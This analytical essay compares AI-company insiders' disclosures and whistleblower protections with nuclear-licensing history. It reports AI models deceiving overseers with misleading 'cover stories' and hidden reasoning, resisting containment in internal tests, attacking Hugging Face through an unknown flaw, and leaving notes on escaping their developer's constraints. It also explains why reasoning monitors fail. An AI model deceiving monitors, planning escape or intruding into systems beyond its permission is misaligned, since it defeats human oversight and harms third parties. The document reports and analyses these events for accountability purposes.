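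Executives' signatures make the letter stronger but less like dissent. In 1976 General Electric's managers disputed their former engineers' view of the danger. In 2026 Amodei signed the warning himself, and OpenAI issued a statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world might at some point need to pace the advance of AI. Challengers could now quote the industry's own leaders on the existence of the risk. The letter offered no evidence on whether a given company was acting as if it believed the warning, which remained in dispute. An executive may also have a commercial reason to prefer a slowdown that binds competitors.

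### First-hand accounts of process

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed their tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date the company had already set. One employee said that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson said that its practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair.

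These accounts were anonymous, but they concerned dates, which can be checked against records. A system card may omit how long the testers had and what they left out. With the insiders' accounts, a legislator or regulator would know to ask when the testers received the final version of the model, which tests they dropped and who set the launch date. A short test can still be a good one, especially if the company has automated most of it. But only the company can show that it automated the testing, and it had little reason to do so before the reports appeared.

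Reports about objections inside the company are harder to find. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 on grounds she disputes. She had opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. A later system card would describe the safeguards as released, but knowing what a senior colleague had thought was missing would help readers judge them.

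At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the fullest account comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he now heads a think tank on AI safety and has sued, saying the company fired him for speaking up. According to Syzov's Ukrainian summary of the complaint, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026), Kim says he repeatedly objected that xAI was not prioritizing safety while developing its chatbot, Grok, and feared that Grok might stir up discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

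In July 2025, Grok publicly posted hateful messages and compared itself to Hitler. Kim's lawyers wrote that this proved him right. His evidence adds the claim that he had warned the company, which the posts could not show. If he put his warnings in writing, xAI should still have them. Until somebody produces them, the claim rests on a document written to win a lawsuit. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, also described Grok's risks to the New York City Council in October 2026.

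Alex Turner gave an unusually detailed account of Google DeepMind in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He says he began in January 2026 by objecting to Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers had killed at least two people. His campaign grew into an attempt to stop a military contract. Turner says he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and methods of oversight, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. By his account, nobody took up the proposal, and Google signed the contract after managers had insisted that it would not sign such a deal.

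Turner spoke out while still on the staff and left afterwards. Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which he said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, that Google accepted it could not veto how its AI was used, and that it had agreed to modify safety filters for the government. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned from DeepMind over its current military contracts, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

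The existence of the proposal is the most valuable part of Turner's story for a challenger. It would show that Google's leaders had a specific alternative in front of them, so they could not say that nobody had thought of one. Others could confirm its date and recipients. His reading of people's motives is harder to confirm, and he warns readers that they cannot verify how he characterises events. Turner considered the restrictions in Google's deal weaker than OpenAI's, while Fortune described the two companies' terms as similar, and only the contracts could settle the disagreement.

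### Documents

"The OpenAI Files" is a long report that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled in June 2025 from legal complaints, social media posts, press articles and open letters. It is not a leak of internal papers. Nolan (2025) writes in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news outlets had already published much of the information. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

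"The OpenAI Files" included previously published doubts about Altman from two of the company's former leaders. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had expressed a similar view. Both remarks came from a journalist's reporting. The collection's new contribution was mainly to gather such material in one place and propose changes to how the company is governed.

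"The OpenAI Files" is useful as an index. An intervenor in a 1970s nuclear licensing dispute would have welcomed a referenced list of every public complaint about a manufacturer. A compilation can also show a pattern that no single article did, by putting a promise from one year beside a departure from the next. But it can make evidence look stronger than it is, because a charge that appears in a book, an article and an open letter may come from the same two or three people. Anyone relying on "The OpenAI Files" has to trace each item back to the person who saw or heard it.

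Meta's rules for its chatbots are a clearer example of what an internal document can show. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. After Reuters asked about those passages, Meta removed them and confirmed that the document was genuine, so nobody had to trust the person who supplied it. Outsiders could have found individual bad conversations by testing the chatbots, but Meta could have called them mistakes. The document showed that Meta had permitted such conversations in writing, so the company had to either defend the rule or change it.

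Such papers have been rare in disputes over the most serious risks. As far as is publicly known, no AI company has yet had to explain a frank internal assessment like the Reed Report.

### The November 2026 account of unreleased models

The largest recent disclosure about unreleased models came from unnamed sources, without documents. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. It mixes observations about the models with opinions about the people in charge, and the two should be assessed differently.

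| What the sources said | Kind of evidence | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | First-hand, for anyone who has used them | A good deal. An unreleased Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of mathematical results |
| The models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests | First-hand for some, hearsay for others | The attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models, but not how often other tests went wrong |
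| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them | First-hand, if the source saw the test records | Nothing without the records or the models |
| Many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released | A report of other people's opinions | Nothing, since nobody published a survey |
| Executives may choose profit over safety | A fear about the future | Only what the companies do next |

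The claim about hidden reasoning matters most. Developers have relied on reading the steps a model writes out before it acts, hoping to catch a dangerous plan in time. If the newest models can reach the same conclusions without writing the steps down, or can write false ones, this check fails just as the models become more capable. The article doesn't name a model, give a rate or describe a test, so readers cannot tell whether the sources meant a few odd transcripts or regular behavior.

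Other parts of the article are weaker evidence than they first appear. One researcher said that models much smarter than people would be able to trick people, but this was a prediction that an outsider could have made. The sources on whether to train new models at all included people outside the two companies, and they disagreed. Some thought the problem of control could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The headline, about models "too powerful to ever release", went further than many of these sources did.

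Neither company denied the account in the replies that Mills printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work. The public would probably not have learned of that delay without the article. The lack of a denial only slightly supports the rest of the account, because companies often decline to discuss unreleased products whether or not a story is accurate.

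Mills's two dozen sources are a large number for a news story but a small share of the staff of two large companies, and Mills presumably heard most from those who were worried. Still, the sources gave challengers a specific subject to pursue, because a company that monitors its models' reasoning must have records of how often the monitoring failed. If either company releases one of these models, readers can compare its system card with what the sources said in November, but the public may never get a system card for models the companies keep for their own use.

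## Exit agreements, retaliation and legal protection

The people who told Axios about unreleased models in November 2026 did not give their names, and they had a lot to lose. In California, where most American frontier AI companies are based, an employer can usually dismiss somebody without giving a reason. Dismissal can cost an AI researcher far more than a salary, because the companies pay their staff partly in equity that vests over several years. An employee who passes on internal information may face a claim for breach of confidence, and also a trade secret claim if a competitor could profit from the information. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law. It may not protect an employee who has good grounds for thinking a model dangerous but cannot name a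 law the company has broken.

Insiders also risk exclusion from their field, as Philip Rittenhouse reportedly found after he testified about emergency cooling. Only a handful of companies do frontier AI work, and they often hire from one another. A court can order a company to reinstate an employee, but it can do little about a competitor that quietly decides not to hire them.

### How a nuclear worker's complaint proceeds

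Congress gave nuclear workers their own protection in 1978, two years after Pollard and the three General Electric engineers resigned, by adding section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act. NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-08* (1984) attributes this to a strong feeling in Congress that people working for utilities and their contractors should be able to contact the agency without losing their jobs. The NRC added its own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, in 1982, and section 210 became section 211 in 1992.

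The *Energy Reorganization Act* covers employees of licensed utilities, licence applicants, and their contractors and subcontractors. Since 2005 it has also covered the NRC's own staff. An employer may not punish them for reporting an alleged violation, refusing to take part in one, testifying before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding, or helping with a proceeding under the nuclear laws. The last protection matters most to intervenors, because it probably covers a worker who helps them prove a contention.

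In 1984 a federal appeals court held that the law's original wording did not protect an inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas who had complained only to his employer, the construction company Brown & Root. Congress amended the law in 1992 to protect reports to an employer, which it put first in its list of protected acts.

A complaint now goes through these steps:

1. The worker files it with the Department of Labor within 180 days of the reprisal. The limit was originally 30 days, which somebody who had just lost a job could easily miss. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* lists the longer deadline among the later amendments.
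2. The worker must make an initial showing that the protected activity was a "contributing factor" in what the employer did. It need not have been the only reason or the main one.
3. The employer can stop the investigation at this point by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, under which a party has to show only that something is more likely than not.
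4. Otherwise the department investigates, in theory within 30 days, and issues an order within 90. Either side can have a hearing, where the same two tests decide the case.
5. If the worker wins, the department orders reinstatement with back pay. It can add compensatory damages, and it can make the employer pay the worker's lawyers and expert witnesses. After a favourable recommendation from the hearing, the worker can return to the job before the final order, though damages have to wait.
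6. If the department has reached no final decision after a year, the worker can start afresh in a federal court.

If an inspector reports in May that a supervisor cancelled the paperwork on a bad weld, and she loses her job in June, the dates and the supervisor's knowledge of her report may be enough for the initial showing. The utility then needs strong evidence that it had another reason for dismissing her, such as a list of planned redundancies drawn up in April. This division of the burden of proof is sensible because the employer holds nearly all the records that explain its decision.

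Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011), a worker who deliberately causes a violation without being instructed to loses this protection. Reporting a problem also does not make anyone immune from discipline for legitimate reasons.

The act also separates the worker's case from the safety question. The NRC may not delay addressing a hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. If the Department of Labor finds no retaliation, the NRC may not treat that as evidence that the plant is safe, since an inspector who deserved to be dismissed might still be right about a weld.

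The Department of Labor compensates the worker, and the NRC's rule allows it to punish retaliation by fining the employer or by refusing, suspending or revoking a licence. Employers must post a notice of these rights where workers will pass it on the way in or out. In February 1984 the NRC reported a recent increase in complaints and suggested that employers could have prevented some of them. Some workers had come to the agency only because nobody had told them that their employer had already fixed the problem.

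It is hard to tell how often the system fails. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC opened more investigations of alleged retaliation in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, but still far fewer than before the pandemic. The drop since then could mean fewer reprisals or fewer people willing to complain. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) records that in July the agency clarified when it would consider a fine in retaliation cases.

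### The settlement that bought a foreman's silence

Section 210 did not stop a company from paying a worker to keep quiet. Joseph Macktal, an electrical foreman at Comanche Peak, had raised safety questions and complained that Brown & Root forced him out, and the two sides settled in January 1987. *NRC Knew of whistle-Blower Payment* (Peterson, 1989) reported that Macktal received $15,000 and his lawyers $20,000. In return, he agreed not to volunteer to testify at the plant's licensing hearings and to resist any subpoena.

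An intervenor could hardly have overcome this. Even one who knew about Macktal and what he had seen would have had to compel him to testify over his opposition.

Macktal later tried to have the agreement set aside. In December 1988 the NRC's commissioners said they saw no violation of federal law or their own rules. They changed their position after a Senate subcommittee took an interest, and an NRC spokesman conceded that the commission had "backed off a little". The subcommittee documented that a second Comanche Peak contractor had paid another employee $30,000, and learned of a similar offer to someone who had raised questions about the Millstone plant in Connecticut.

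On 27 April 1989 the NRC sent a notice to utilities, reactor manufacturers and engineering companies. Victor Stello, who had apologised to the advisory committee in 1976 over the missing spray tests, signed it. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Workers Silence Probed* (1989) quoted the notice's examples of unacceptable agreement terms, which included any limit on an employee or their lawyer giving safety information to NRC staff.

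The companies had to review their past agreements as well as their current ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the process in a letter to a senator three years later. Companies that found restrictive clauses had to send the agreements to the agency and tell the workers concerned that they could speak freely. If the agency found that an agreement might be restrictive, it told the worker by certified mail to disregard the restriction and asked about any safety issues the worker had held back. It sent no letter to three people, including Macktal, because it was already in contact with them. In March 1990 it banned such clauses by rule.

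The ban is now paragraph (f) of 10 CFR 50.7. No agreement about pay or conditions of employment, including a settlement, may "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" a worker from protected activity. The word "discourage" matters because a company could otherwise leave workers formally free to talk but make them repay money if they did. But the ban mainly protects what workers tell the NRC or their employer, and it does not mention newspapers.

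The NRC said it already knew of the safety concerns Macktal listed in a 1989 affidavit and had resolved them when he first raised them. If so, his silence did the public little harm, but nobody outside the agency could have known that while the agreement was in force.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used a similar agreement on a larger scale. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported on the papers the company gave departing employees. According to her description, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the papers barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

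The company had already promised these employees equity as part of their pay. According to documents Vox published, departing employees with vested equity had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. The company could also stop people who kept their equity from selling it, which makes equity in a private company worth very little in practice.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, risking equity that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They advocate for whistleblowers, but neither the agreement's terms nor his refusal is in serious dispute.

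Sam Altman apologised within days of the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained papers that senior executives had signed. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took these to suggest that Altman did know. He had signed documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over employees' equity. This shows that he approved the powers, but not that he had read every page or knew how managers used them when people left.

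OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them. It probably never took back any equity, but the threat could work without being carried out, since the company had no reason to act against people who signed and stayed silent.

A reader in 2023 might have noticed that few former OpenAI employees criticised the company, and concluded that they were satisfied. Because the exit agreement was secret, outsiders could not account for its effect on what former employees said.

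### The complaint to the SEC and the "Right to Warn"

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding a person from telling the agency about possible violations of securities law. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism.

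This use of an existing law was clever but narrow. The SEC protects investors, and its rule covers reports to the SEC. An employee who thinks a model could help someone make a pathogen would have to explain how the company had misled its investors about that risk.

A month earlier, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for something broader in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because those laws deal with illegal conduct, while nobody yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to accept four principles:

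- no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and no loss of vested equity because of it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

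VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, which reprinted the letter, noted that OpenAI had just formed a safety and security committee that included many of its directors. A committee of directors is a reasonable place to take a complaint about a manager, but it is less useful for a complaint about a decision the directors approved.

The last principle is the most contentious because it lets the employee decide when the other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first.

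### The law in December 2026

Legislators have since written part of the letter into law. The table sets the main AI provisions beside the nuclear one.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 211, for nuclear power | Employees of utilities, their contractors, the NRC and the Department of Energy | Alleged violations of nuclear law | Their employer, the NRC, Congress, or a federal or state proceeding |
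| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and individual contractors in any industry | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, including legislators |
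| The EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Their employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public |
| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager with power to act |

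SB 53 gave the people it covers more protection. As Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* noted, it requires certain companies to set up anonymous reporting channels and restricts the confidentiality terms that companies may impose. As with nuclear workers, once a worker who sues shows that her report contributed to the reprisal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence of another reason.

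But it covers few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, may see a danger before the safety team does and still not qualify.

The threshold for harm is also high. Sayidali and colleagues give it as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof that the harm will happen. But an employee who expected a model to break into one company's network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would have had to argue that the same weakness could lead to harm on that scale.

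Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The act has no whistleblower protection, so workers must rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Section 740 is broader than SB 53 in most respects because it covers any employee and includes dangers short of a catastrophe. However, workers must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body, and most frontier AI staff work in California.

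European rules give the most protection to people who go public. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have not acted in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The directive covers only breaches of law, but this matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The main limit is geographic, because an engineer in San Francisco can use this channel but will get little help from the directive if her American employer then dismisses her.

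The federal bill would help many more of the people who build these models. Senators Chuck Grassley, Chris Coons and four others introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May of that year. Workers could take a retaliation claim to a jury if the Department of Labor had not decided it within 180 days, and those who won would be entitled to reinstatement and twice their lost pay. No contract, including an exit agreement, could waive these rights, and no company could force a worker into arbitration first. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), restrictive severance and nondisclosure terms discourage disclosures to the government.

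Its central phrase, a "substantial and specific danger", comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read the phrase to require a catastrophe. The wording would let an AI worker report a danger that no law yet addresses. Such wording is less necessary in Section 211, because the NRC's regulations are so detailed that a nuclear worker with a safety concern can usually find one to cite.

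The bill protects only a "lawful act", so it may not cover a disclosure that contains a trade secret. It also uses the complaint procedure from an aviation law, which gives workers 90 days to file, half the time nuclear workers get.

Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December. Neither version is law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a separate Senate draft would let the government block models but would also override state AI laws. The draft's final wording would determine whether SB 53's protection for workers survives.

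### Disclosures to the press and campaign groups

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists or campaign groups among the people a worker may tell, and section 740 covers only disclosures to supervisors and public bodies. Most publicly known disclosures by AI staff went to journalists or campaign groups. The sources who told reporters about rushed tests at OpenAI in 2024 had no clear protection under any of these laws, and neither did Mills's sources two years later.

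Nuclear workers who talked to newspapers were not certain to be protected either, because Section 211 does not mention the press. They could argue that doing so was part of "any other action to carry out the purposes of this Act", but a judge would have to agree.

The more important difference is that a nuclear worker could help a campaign group by serving as a witness in a licensing case, which the law would treat as taking part in a proceeding, while an AI worker who helps a similar group has only talked to outsiders.

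There is a reasonable argument for protecting disclosures to officials but not to journalists, since an official can check a charge and keep dangerous details secret, while a journalist has no duty to do either. The distinction is harder to defend when officials do not respond. The European directive protects workers who go public in that case, but workers in the United States who go to the press after trying a regulator without result have no assured protection.

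Some disclosures also lack clear legal protection because of their subject. Zoë Hitzig objected to advertising and Alex Turner to a military contract, and no American law in the table clearly covers such disagreements about policy. An employee who knows that a company gave its safety team far less computing power than promised is in a similar position, unless the shortfall creates a specific danger or breaks a safety plan the company was legally required to follow.

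### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had let the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical contact.

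The former employees gave these accounts:

- Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.
- Korbak wrote that the company told him by word of mouth that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing.
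- Wang wrote that the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get it removed.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the three employees' letter to the company, such as continuing to work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

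*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 Fortune article by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch, presented the case as proof that voluntary oversight fails. It noted that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord under which companies would work with an independent evaluator. The authors were not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers and Turner had left Google DeepMind in protest. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it does not show why the company acted. A company about to give outsiders more access has a stronger reason to enforce its rules on what staff may share with them.

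Balesni and Korbak probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since they investigated a serious incident. But what Korbak told METR was not a protected disclosure, even if talking to METR was his job, because METR is not a public authority or a superior. The federal bill would not have changed this, because it does not list outside evaluators either.

They would do better if they could point to a warning they had given inside the company. According to the Fortune article, Balesni had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. If he had told a superior about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger during that work, SB 53 would protect that conversation. It might not protect general advocacy for a safer policy.

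If any of the three got that far, OpenAI would have to produce the policy, the dates of the alleged violations and evidence of how it had treated other people who did the same. The last of these would be most interesting in Wang's case, because by her own account she opened an executive's email, and many employers would discipline somebody for that. According to the Fortune article, she said she did it by accident and reported it within minutes. The question would be whether OpenAI dismisses people for such a lapse when they have not been outspoken about safety.

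Without such a hearing, outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence for its conclusion, and the former employees have described only the parts they know. The public could not judge the earlier dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed OpenAI's planned adult mode, either.

A nuclear worker in Korbak's place would have been talking to an NRC inspector, and the law would have protected what they said about a possible violation. AI companies now rely on private evaluators for some of what inspectors do, but staff who deal with these evaluators don't have the rights of a worker who talks to an inspector. The 2024 letter asked for a safe route to an independent organisation, but legislators left that part out.

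The three warned that their dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues. That is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing them, because people who are unsure what is allowed tend to hold back more than they need to.

### The case for confidentiality

Frontier AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than most employers. Somebody who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its safeguards. Details of training methods could help a competitor or a hostile government catch up. Under the federal bill, a lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI is serious enough to report.

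Publishing evidence of a danger can itself cause harm. The most convincing proof that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon is a transcript of that help, which could help others too. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown software flaw, and an employee who published the details before anyone fixed it would have helped other attackers. Test records may also contain customers' data. Internal reviewers may write less frankly if they expect the press to publish their reports, as General Electric argued about the Reed Report.

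A company cannot let each employee decide what to share with outsiders. People who see one part of a project may misjudge what an outsider could do with information about it, and someone with a grievance may use safety to justify a leak. The nuclear rule allowed for this by leaving employers free to discipline workers for legitimate reasons.

These arguments justify less secrecy than companies have claimed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help another company copy a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. Knowing when testers received a model, or who overruled them, would not help anyone build a weapon.

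Most of the security arguments are against publishing information. They are much weaker against disclosing it to an official who can keep it secret, as the NRC kept proprietary reactor designs secret. They give no support to a lifelong ban on criticism, which would have stopped a former OpenAI employee from criticizing even the company's published system cards.

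## Where AI insiders' evidence can be tested

An official who receives a warning in confidence still has to find out whether it is true. In reactor licensing, an intervenor could raise an insider's charge as a contention, demand the documents behind it and cross-examine the people responsible before the plant began operating. Frontier AI companies can release a model without a licence or a public hearing, so outsiders have none of these rights. They have to test insiders' claims through courts, regulators and committees that exist mainly for other purposes.

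### What the US government sees before a release

The US government gets to examine some models early. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told several departments to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies use classified tests to measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example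 of these partners.

The order cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence, and it gives nobody a right enforceable against the government. Just Security argued that the president would in any case have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to lawfully require permission to release a model.

Under this arrangement, a citizens' group gets no notice that a company has submitted a model, and it has no board to petition or public record to read. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that the framework was still secret and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the government's earlier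 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

The Freedom of Information Act would probably not help outsiders test insiders' evidence. The NSA's tests are classified. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the government may withhold documents a company hands over voluntarily if the company does not usually publish them. In 2019 the Supreme Court also dropped the requirement to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, a test that General Electric and the NRC had fought over for years.

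The framework is also narrow. An insider might have evidence that a model hid its reasoning or that the company's testers ran out of time, but a test of hacking ability would not address either claim.

The government may have more power to restrict models than the word "voluntary" suggests. Days after the order, the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. The administration held no hearing at which Anthropic's critics or staff could have tested its reasons.

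### The other forums

The table compares the places where an AI insider's evidence might end up with a reactor licensing board.

| Forum | Who can bring a case | Who can compel documents | Questioning under oath | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing board | People whose interests the plant might affect could join the case | The parties, through discovery | Yes, by the parties | Refusal of the licence, or conditions on it |
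| Civil court | Somebody with a legal claim, usually for their own loss | The parties, through discovery | Yes, before and during a trial | Damages, or an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) |
| State attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general, often before suing | Sometimes in the investigation, and at any trial | Nothing directly, but a court can impose penalties and injunctions |
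| Congressional committee | Its members decide what to investigate | The committee | Often, by members | Nothing directly, but Congress can change the law |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | The attorney general | At any trial | A court can impose up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Office | The office itself | The office, which can also demand access to a model | No public cross-examination | Fines, and restriction or withdrawal of a model |
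| The press | Anyone a reporter will listen to | Nobody | No | Nothing |

Several of these bodies have stronger powers than a licensing board had. The AI Office, for example, can test a model itself, whereas a board relied on the parties and the regulatory staff. But except in a civil court, outsiders have lost control over how their evidence is tested, because somebody else decides whether to pursue it, which questions to ask and whether to publish the answers.

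A congressional hearing can publicize an insider's claim without testing it. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems. The claim was important and first-hand, and access logs could have confirmed or refuted it, but no OpenAI witness was present to respond. In 1976 the reactor advisory committee made General Electric answer its former engineers' charges in detail, but Congress has no comparable body for charges by AI engineers.

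Under SB 53, companies report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, and members of the public can too. But reporting an incident does not make someone a party to any proceeding, and the state can keep the report confidential. The AI Office can likewise use an insider's tip to decide which documents to demand, without telling the insider what it found.

### What attorneys general have asked for

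State attorneys general have so far done the most to obtain companies' internal records. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). The subpoena's subjects included advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and OpenAI's models and internal policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect its customers.

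Most of this concerns harm to people using ChatGPT. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which the state announced on 24 August, is much closer to the disputes in which safety staff have spoken out. It contains sixteen requests about the July attack on Hugging Face, the tests that led to it and any similar incidents. In the eighth, the state asks OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern or complaint about the safety or security of any model testing. In the ninth, it asks for all documents about those concerns.

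Since Zion, intervenors had struggled to request evidence they did not know existed. The Black Fox intervenors could ask for the Reed Report only because former employees had told them about it. Alabama avoided this problem by asking for internal objections as a class, so it did not need to know who had objected or to what. OpenAI may well argue that the request is too broad, since "any model testing" has no limit in time and goes far beyond the attack.

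Press disclosures also shaped the subpoena. Its thirteenth request, citing a Reuters article that relied on unnamed sources, concerns a report that a model had left "notes apparently for future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Those sources could not make OpenAI produce the notes, but an attorney general who had read about the notes could demand every document on the subject.

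The eighth request could both help and harm the employees. An official record of a complaint would be useful evidence for anyone the company later dismissed. But the request also makes the company list its internal critics, some of whom may have spoken up only because they expected to stay anonymous outside their team.

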